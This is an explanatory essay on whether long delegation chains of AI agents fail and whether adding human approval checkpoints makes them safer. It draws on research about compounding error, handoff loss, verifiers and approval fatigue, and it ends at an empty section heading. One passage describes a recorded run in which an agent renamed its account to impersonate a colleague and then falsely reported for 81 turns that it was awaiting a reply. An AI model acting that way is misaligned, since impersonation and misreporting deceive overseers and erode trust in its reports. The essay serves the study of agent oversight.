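# Do long chains of AI agents reliably fail, and do more human checkpoints make them safer?

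## AI agents, delegation chains and human checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools in pursuit of a task. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use, an agent can run code, edit files, send messages or pay invoices. Many of the most advanced agents of 2025 still worked inside a single conversation, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By early 2026, some systems combined several agents and ran for hours on their own. A delegation chain forms when a person gives a task to an agent and that agent passes all or part of it to other agents.

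Even if a long chain of AI agents fails often, requiring a person to approve more of the steps won't necessarily make it safer, because the approvals might catch none of the failures. People who want more approvals because they think long chains fail too reliably to be left alone therefore need a separate argument that approvals would help. A chain that rarely fails might still warrant one careful check by a person before it spends money.

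### A purchase passed through three agents

Suppose an office manager needs twenty chairs for a new meeting room. They must cost no more than £3,000 in total, arrive by the 14th, and be returnable, because nobody has measured the room yet. The manager gives the task to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator passes the job to a search agent, which reads suppliers' websites and chooses a chair. The search agent passes its choice to a purchasing agent, which holds the company's card details and places the order.

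A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, information or permission to another, so this chain has two. The information usually passes as a written note, which can leave things out. If the search agent writes "order 20 of model K, delivery by the 14th", the purchasing agent cannot know that the chairs had to be returnable. It may pick the cheaper non-returnable option and still follow its instructions exactly. Permission is also passed on, so the purchasing agent is now spending the manager's money on another agent's instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, starts from the argument that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into pieces.

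A checkpoint is a point at which work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. For the chairs, the obvious place for one is just before payment. Software work can have far more. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent by default asks for approval before every file it writes and every command it runs, so nobody can leave it to do a large task unattended.

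Agents sometimes pause for reasons other than a checkpoint. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, and refuse. The purchasing agent should ask for permission if the total comes to £3,100. If it lacks the delivery address, it should ask for the address, because the manager's approval would not help. Some checks don't need a person. A verifier is a program, test or model that checks a result before the next step uses it. For example, a few lines of code can compare the total with £3,000.

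### Depth, length and harm

Depth is the number of handoffs between the person and the agent that acts. In the chairs example, it is two. Length is the number of steps in the whole run. The search agent could open three hundred web pages without adding depth, and a one-line request could pass through six agents in only a dozen steps.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures the length of a task in actions, elapsed time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It distinguishes length from autonomy, the share of decisions that an agent takes without a person. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single count defines a long task. They also point out that failure lengthens a run, since repeated attempts can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Plots of failures against length can therefore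 be misleading, because some of the long runs are long because they were already failing.

A task can also fail without causing harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely. If the search agent finds no chair under the limit and reports this, the task has failed but nobody is worse off. If twenty good but non-returnable chairs arrive on the 14th, the order looks complete but breaks one of the manager's conditions. If two hundred non-returnable chairs arrive, the order was an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost.

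Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in which the step count was a poor measure of harm. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

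### What "reliably fail" can mean

The claim that long chains reliably fail has at least three readings, and evidence for one is often useless for another.

The claim that long chains reliably fail can mean that they usually do not finish. Whether that is true depends on the model and the task. A single run of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models turn a profit in most runs, yet every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. Such a system is unreliable, but it does not fail in most runs.

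The claim that long chains reliably fail can mean that chains fail more often as they grow. This is the idea of compounding error, in which each added step lowers a run's chance of success when errors are carried forward uncorrected. In the simplest version, the run's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) applies the idea to depth. It estimates that two tiers of agents keep about 54% of what a single undivided agent keeps, and calls that penalty an upper bound. Chains that fail more often as they grow can still succeed nearly every time at the sizes people actually use.

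The claim can also mean that long chains are unsafe whatever their design. As a claim about errors, this is false. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps of a disk-moving puzzle without a mistake, by having model calls vote on each move. But a wrong move in a puzzle has no effect outside it, so this result doesn't show whether a long chain that can spend on a company card is safe.

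### The argument from failure

The case against leaving long chains alone has four premises:

1. Each step can go wrong.
2. Later steps carry errors forward instead of correcting them.
3. Handoffs lose part of what the person intended and blur who is responsible.
4. Failure does harm.

From these, people conclude that long chains are unsafe unless a person approves more of the steps.

There is good evidence that errors persist, though it comes mostly from runs that went badly. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full record of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A sample made up only of failures cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures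 Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In runs that depended on a single first mistake, the agent never recovered in 69.5% and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Agents therefore recovered in roughly three in ten of these runs, so errors have a strong tendency to persist but do not always do so.

Handoffs lose information even when every agent does its best. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss for every model it tested, and explains that a handoff note carries conclusions, so it leaves out observations that the writer could not yet interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats each handoff as another chance for the instruction to lose some of its intent. Responsibility also becomes spread across the chain. By the time the non-returnable chairs arrive, the search agent has dropped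 the condition, the purchasing agent has not asked about it and the orchestrator has not checked. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because no one can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several handoffs away.

The premise about harm is the weakest as a general claim. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% were judged irreversible, a category that included sending an email to a customer. The classifying model had a limited view of what happened in customers' systems. Still, at that rate a run of 500 actions would contain four irreversible ones on average, although such actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Whether any of them is harmful depends on what the agent can access.

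### The argument for more checkpoints

Grant all of that, and it still remains to show that a person would catch the error. The argument for adding a checkpoint needs five premises:

1. The reviewer sees the error.
2. The reviewer attends to it.
3. The reviewer judges it independently.
4. The reviewer can stop the action in time.
5. The harm prevented exceeds the cost of reviewing.

A checkpoint is itself a short chain of steps. The reviewer has to see the relevant details, pay attention to them, judge them correctly and stop the action if it is bad. A bad action gets through if any of these steps fails. If the manager's approval screen reads "20 × model K, £2,840, delivery on the 12th" but omits the terms of return, even a very careful manager will approve the request. If the terms are there but this is the fortieth request of the morning, the manager may be rubber-stamping, which means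 approving requests without judging them. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate.

The manager can read every line and still not judge the work independently. If the screen also shows "all requirements met", the manager may accept that claim without checking it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own observation or judgement. Having another agent review the work may not help if both agents run on the same model and misread the same sentence. Errors that two agents or reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and a second check adds little protection against them.

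The timing of an approval prompt matters as much as the reviewer's attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that prompts can arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. They can also fail to arrive. One user of the open-source agent OpenClaw, quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), ran it on a machine without a screen and found that the approval dialogs "never actually appear".

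Two rates matter in judging a human checkpoint. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Reviews also cause delay, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating. The contented users in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* mostly set their controls before a run or looked at the result afterwards. One kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". Their posts are evidence of which controls people find bearable, but they don't show whether those controls prevent harm.

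### Who holds which position

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, written at the AI company Hugging Face. They rank systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They define "fully autonomous" systems as those that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Depending on how strictly one reads it, that definition covers any coding agent or only one with no fixed limits on what its code may do.

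Mitchell and colleagues (2025) favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. Their strongest argument is that risk grows with the control a person gives up. An agent given access to a bank account for shopping, for example, could also empty it. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. This example supports independent checking more than it supports approval, because those people had a second source of information, while someone approving an agent's action may have only the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues drew on product descriptions, case studies and earlier research, and did not measure failure rates. They do not claim that long chains usually fail or that a person must approve every step.

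Anthropic, which sells AI agents, defends longer autonomous runs. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Its best evidence is how experienced users of its coding agent behave. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. None of these figures measures harm prevented, and Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. Software is also unusually easy to test,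 so the pattern may not carry over to law or medicine.

Some people without a product to sell also doubt that agents can be kept safe by having people approve every step. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour, but he noted that Anthropic's automated alternative still let some damaging actions through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes human approval of each action as impossible as chains lengthen. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

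*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, still supports human oversight but argues that a person's presence does not make it reliable. A proper review requires someone to judge each decision as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and everything it has already done. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Their remedies include reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole, so they are not asking for more approval clicks either. They disagree with Anthropic about how experience changes users. The company sees signs that it sharpens their sense of when to step in, while Mitchell and colleagues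 expect long use of agents to weaken it.

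## Do errors multiply with every step?

Suppose that buying the twenty chairs takes 50 steps, counting every search, page and form, and that each step has a 2% chance of going wrong. The order comes out right only if all 50 steps do. The chance that the first two go right is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.98, so the chance that all 50 go right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the run succeeds with probability pⁿ.

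Figures like these are common on blogs. tianpan.co's *The 95% Reliability Illusion* (2026) warns that a ten-step agent with 95% reliability per step fails 40% of the time, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. O'Reilly's *the hidden cost of agentic failure* derives a "reliability tax" on multi-agent systems by treating each agent's task as an independent trial with a fixed chance of success. These numbers are calculated from assumed success rates, not measured by counting failed runs.

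### What the formula assumes

The formula holds if every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, a single error ruins the run, and nothing repairs an error. Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the 36% substantially.

Unequal error rates slightly lower the chance that a run succeeds. If 49 of the steps have a 1% error rate and one has a 51% error rate, the average is still 2%, but only 30% of runs succeed.

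More runs succeed when errors cluster in some of them. Suppose half of all purchases are easy and never go wrong, and the other half go wrong at 4% per step. The average is 2% again, but about 56% of runs now succeed, because many of the errors fall in runs that had already failed.

Many errors are also harmless. If an agent misreads the price of a chair it was never going to choose, the office still gets the right chairs. If only one error in four matters, the success rate rises to 78%.

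### Repair, and verifiers that share the agent's mistakes

Repairing errors changes the result most. If a verifier checks every step and repairs 90% of the errors before the next step uses the output, the rate of surviving errors falls from 2% to 0.2% per step. A 50-step chain then has about a 90% chance (0.998⁵⁰) of finishing with no surviving errors.

Even with a verifier, success still declines as runs get longer. A verifier that catches a fixed 90% of errors lets runs grow about ten times longer before success falls to the same rate, so at 500 steps it is back to 37%. If the verifier also turns 1% of good steps into bad ones by "correcting" them, success over 50 steps drops from 90% to 55%.

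The bigger problem is that the 90% has to apply to the errors that this particular agent makes. Suppose the two have correlated errors, so that the verifier approves some of the agent's mistakes every time but still catches 90% of the rest. The results for the 50-step purchase are:

| Share of the agent's errors that the verifier also makes | Surviving errors per step | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
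| None | 0.2% | 90% |
| One fifth | 0.56% | 76% |
| Half | 1.1% | 58% |
| All | 2% | 36% |

More checking of the same kind does little to help. If a verifier shares half of the agent's mistakes, it can raise the success rate only to 61%, even if it catches all the others. Ten more copies of that verifier would miss the same mistakes, so they could not raise the rate further.

Models seem to be more lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. The judge was consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it started from a fresh context and wasn't told which model had written it. Starting a new conversation is therefore not enough to make a check independent.

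Using a different company's model probably helps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as verifiers of agents' work, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures compare one verifier with another, so they can't go directly into the first column of the table. The paper also found that verifiers invented requirements, which can lead them to reject good steps.

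Agents can also repair their own errors, but this depends heavily on whether anything alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, most eventually recovered from explicit error messages, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse when there was no error signal. Delay also makes recovery harder. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer applications and found that unaided recovery fell to 0% when the error was 20 or 25 steps back, partly because the relevant history had dropped out of the model's context. Training on examples of recovery helped with delayed errors that were still in context.

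In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation in 31% of cases, but no response removed the faulty state. They also found that returning the agent to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

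Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so testing the formula requires another measure of length. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task by how long it takes a person. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research, to examine whether an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

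If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. The chance is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting through each minute without failing and n is the number of minutes. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. For the agent buying chairs, with a 2% chance of error per step, the half-life is about 34 steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

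If the model is right, the tasks on which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data, the lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered the difference between a third and a quarter to be within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

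People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but he also pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same effect.

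There was already a hint that a constant rate was too simple for agents as well. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. The half-life model predicts that it would be about three times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. On this curve, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the timescale and k sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the agent has a half-life. The risk falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1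 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

This raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can complete reliably. On a task four times as long as its 50% length, an agent with a half-life succeeds 6% of the time, while one with a k of 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time. For an agent whose 50% length is one hour, the half-life model gives a 99% length of 52 seconds, and the Weibull curve gives about three seconds. METR's preferred curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length twenty times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concluded that lengths at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs at least that level of reliability.

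### The same steps in a longer task

Even the finding that risk declines may come from mixing different tasks. In the earlier purchase example, half the purchases are easy and half have a 4% error rate at every step. Neither kind gets safer as it goes on. But the hard ones tend to fail early, so easy ones make up a growing share of the longer successful runs, and risk appears to fall when all the purchases are plotted together. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

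Zhao (2026) proved the footnote's point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within each task is at least 0.6, so the risk within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant risk, the usual fit gave a k of 0.53.

Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. If differences between tasks account for most failures, two runs of the same task will usually succeed or fail together. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure declines within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for the five strongest models suggested that this risk rises. In the newer release, that result disappeared for every strong model when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times METR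 had measured rather than estimated.

All of these analyses assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments, with the main tests registered in advance. Each problem was a chain of simple sums in which every answer fed into the next, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 when 24 more steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored about 32 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task continued to step 96.

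The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the effect.

The experiments also test the pⁿ formula. If errors are as likely in the second half of a problem as in the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's success rate was about 50 percentage points below that square. With gpt-oss-20b and 96 steps, it was 13 points below the corresponding prediction. For at least some problems, errors were more frequent in the second half, so the formula was too optimistic.

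When Zhao split the task by giving Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and setting the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to about what it had been on short tasks. Outside an experiment, something would have to verify that value first. The two models tested were also fairly small and did arithmetic without tools or an environment, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent buying chairs.

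### Small gains and earlier mistakes

The arithmetic that makes long runs look hopeless also makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level, s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that is right 98% of the time has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99% it can take 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can take 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent run about ten times as long at the same odds.

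Sinha and colleagues derived this by assuming that accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that the model never corrects itself. They compared these assumptions with those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which had a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Then they tested whether accuracy is constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and named one word at each turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge of the world.

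All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on.

One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models, but they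 were still prone to self-conditioning.

This breaks the assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't change the 36%. If any error ruins the purchase, later errors don't affect the outcome. Self-conditioning matters when a run can still succeed after an error, because each mistake then makes the next more likely and gives the verifier more to catch. It also suggests that a repair should remove the wrong answer from the record as well as add the right one. Deleting the earlier history reduced the effect in their experiments.

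Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and the task they were tested on, adding up numbers, is much simpler than most work. Zhao's later experiments also used reasoning models and still found that longer tasks made the same steps harder, so reasoning before answering does not remove every effect of length.

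### A million steps by voting

At a rate of one error per 10,000 steps, a system would be expected to make about a hundred errors over a million steps, so it would have almost no chance of finishing without one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* avoided this problem by splitting the task as finely as possible and correcting errors at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

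The system worked as follows:

1. Each model call handled a single move. It received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong.
3. It kept asking for answers to the same move until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes.
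4. It passed the winning position to a fresh call, which saw nothing of the earlier discussion.

The power of the method comes from the third step. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead. The two differ only in that k right votes have replaced k wrong ones, so the odds of a wrong result are ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore:

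1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run.

In the chair purchase, where p is 0.98, a right vote is 49 times as likely as a wrong one. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per step to about one in 118,000 (49 × 49 × 49), and all 50 steps go right 99.96% of the time. At that error rate, the million-move puzzle would still have about nine wrong moves. With a lead of five votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is over 99%. Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by 49, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

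The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. The researchers first measured its error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that a lead of three would give a 95% chance of a perfect run. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Each call had to cover very few moves because voting depends on calls giving the same answer. If one call covers 50 moves, two answers count as the same only if all 50 moves match, and at a 2% error rate the chance that a call gets them all right is back to 36%. According to the paper's cost formula, at that rate batches of 50 moves would cost nearly three times as much as single moves, and batches of 1,000 would cost hundreds of millions of times as much. This may be why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting, which they applied to the result of a whole turn containing many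 steps.

For voting to work, the right answer also has to be the most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time on some step and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a lead of five lowers it to 12%. The experiment came closer to this problem than its perfect score suggests. When the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Even in the successful run, which discarded such answers, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

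The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every move has one correct answer, so a program can count identical votes and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand. The instructions included the strategy, so the agents didn't have to work out a plan. A task like "Choose a suitable chair" has many acceptable answers, so votes would be split among them. If the note to the search agent didn't say the chair must be returnable, every vote would be based on the same incomplete note, and the agents might unanimously choose one that isn't. The votes also have to be proposals rather than actions, because an agent can compare five draft orders but should only pay for one.

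### Which part is a theorem

Part of the argument that errors compound follows from probability alone. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. This is true even if the error rates differ and depend on one another. If the chance of a fatal, unrepaired error also stays above some fixed level above zero at every step, however low, a long enough run will almost certainly fail.

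Researchers have to measure whether agents meet those conditions, how often they make errors, what share of the errors do damage, and what share get repaired. The length at which real runs start to fail depends on all of these, and on what agents lose when they hand work to one another. For the chair purchase, with its 2% error rate, a verifier would have to catch and repair about 95% of errors for a 50-step run to succeed 95% of the time, and 99.7% of errors for a 1,000-step run to do the same.

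## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

A handoff can ruin the chair purchase even if every agent does its own job perfectly. The note from one agent to the next may leave out something the manager wanted or something the first agent had learned. The second agent may receive more power than the manager meant to give. When several agents share a job, it may be no one's responsibility to check the whole job.

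### Intent

The manager set four conditions: twenty chairs, a total of £3,000 or less, delivery by the 14th, and the right to return them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the loss of such conditions as an agency cost, economists' term for what people lose by having someone else act for them. Between an employer and an employee, this cost comes mostly from conflicting interests, but an AI agent can create it without having any interests of its own. This happens because people cannot write down everything they want, the agent reads sources they never see, and they usually see its results but not the steps behind them.

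In the book's model, if each handoff loses the person's intent with probability ε, the probability that it has been lost after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. At an assumed 3% per handoff, this is about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The term (1 − ε)ᵏ is pⁿ with handoffs in place of steps.

The book also uses "14%" to mean two different things. If it is the chance that the request has gone wrong at all, then 86% of five-handoff chains deliver what the manager wanted. If it is the share of the request that has gone missing, the risk is much higher, because one missing condition is enough to leave the office with chairs it can't send back. Suppose each handoff has a 3% chance of dropping each of the four conditions. After five handoffs, an average of 14% of the conditions are missing, but the chance that at least one is missing is 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

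On either meaning, the formula assumes that lost information is never recovered. That is reasonable when each agent sees only the previous agent's note, but wrong when the manager's original message travels with the note. Suppose each agent that receives a distorted request has an even chance of correcting it against the original. The share of chains carrying a distorted request then levels off at just under 6%, however many handoffs there are. In general, it levels off at ε/(ε + r), where r is the chance of correcting a distorted request at each handoff. Like the 3%, the even chance is invented, but any fixed chance of correction makes the share level off instead of climbing towards 100%.

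The easiest remedy is to attach the original request to every note, but this doesn't help with wishes that the manager never wrote down. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current agents will do almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding can pass through a chain without being caught. A capable agent may also leave out details that a weaker one needs, and agents trained to be agreeable tend not to question their instructions.

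They propose building agents that question an ambiguous request, even a harmless one, or take it back to a person. They also suggest that an agent should keep dividing a task until somebody can check the result of each part precisely, and only then hand it over. "Find suitable chairs" would become a quantity, a price, a date and a returns policy, all of which a short program can check. A program still couldn't check whether the chairs are comfortable, because that is a matter of opinion.

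### Context

An agent that has read three hundred web pages can't fit everything it learned into a note for the next agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps one continuous record of its work, but a team has to compress that record into messages and spend some of its effort writing and reading them.

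To measure the effect, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the video game Minecraft, office work, software engineering and command-line work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and either the single agent or a kind of team. Within each benchmark, every configuration had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

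| Architecture | How it works | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and nothing checks their combined output | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | As centralised, but the agents also talk to one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

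The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 81%. This work is easy to divide because one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations.

On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The fixed token budget made this worse, because each message left fewer tokens for planning. A team with a larger budget might do less badly.

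On the other four benchmarks, the best team beat a single agent by at most 9%, and on software engineering every team did slightly worse than a single agent. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than single agents. A centralised team also took about 28 turns per task, compared with about seven for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the tokens in each run's record. A score of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. A separate measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the table's averages, independent teams fail on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%.

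The 17.2 figure also doesn't describe a delegation chain, because independent agents never hand work to each other. The paper puts their rate of coordination failures at 0% because they don't coordinate, so it is hard to say what 17.2 measures. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no detectable effect on success. The plain success rates are better evidence for central checking. Teams with an orchestrator that checks results do about as well as one agent working alone, and teams without any checking do clearly worse.

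An orchestrator can recover some context. The rate of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established was 24% in independent teams and 8% in centralised ones, compared with a baseline of 16% to 25%.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which architecture suits which task. It has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back for testing. A four-parameter version that uses only the AI model's general ability and the number of tools and agents explains 36%. The full model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the held-back configurations. When the researchers tried it on three newer AI models, it wrongly recommended the hybrid design each time.

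They are most confident that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold matched 94% of the cases on two of the benchmarks. But the term in their statistical model that tests the idea is no longer significant once they account for similarities between results from the same benchmark. They tested the three newer models only on web research, where the best team still beat the single agent, by 7% with one model and by around 40% with the other two.

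For the chairs, this suggests sending several agents to search different suppliers and then having one agent compare the terms, work out the total and place the order. That agent should be able to open the suppliers' pages as well as read the summaries. None of the teams in the experiment went deeper than an orchestrator and its sub-agents, so the results can't show how much context survives five or ten handoffs.

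### Limits on authority

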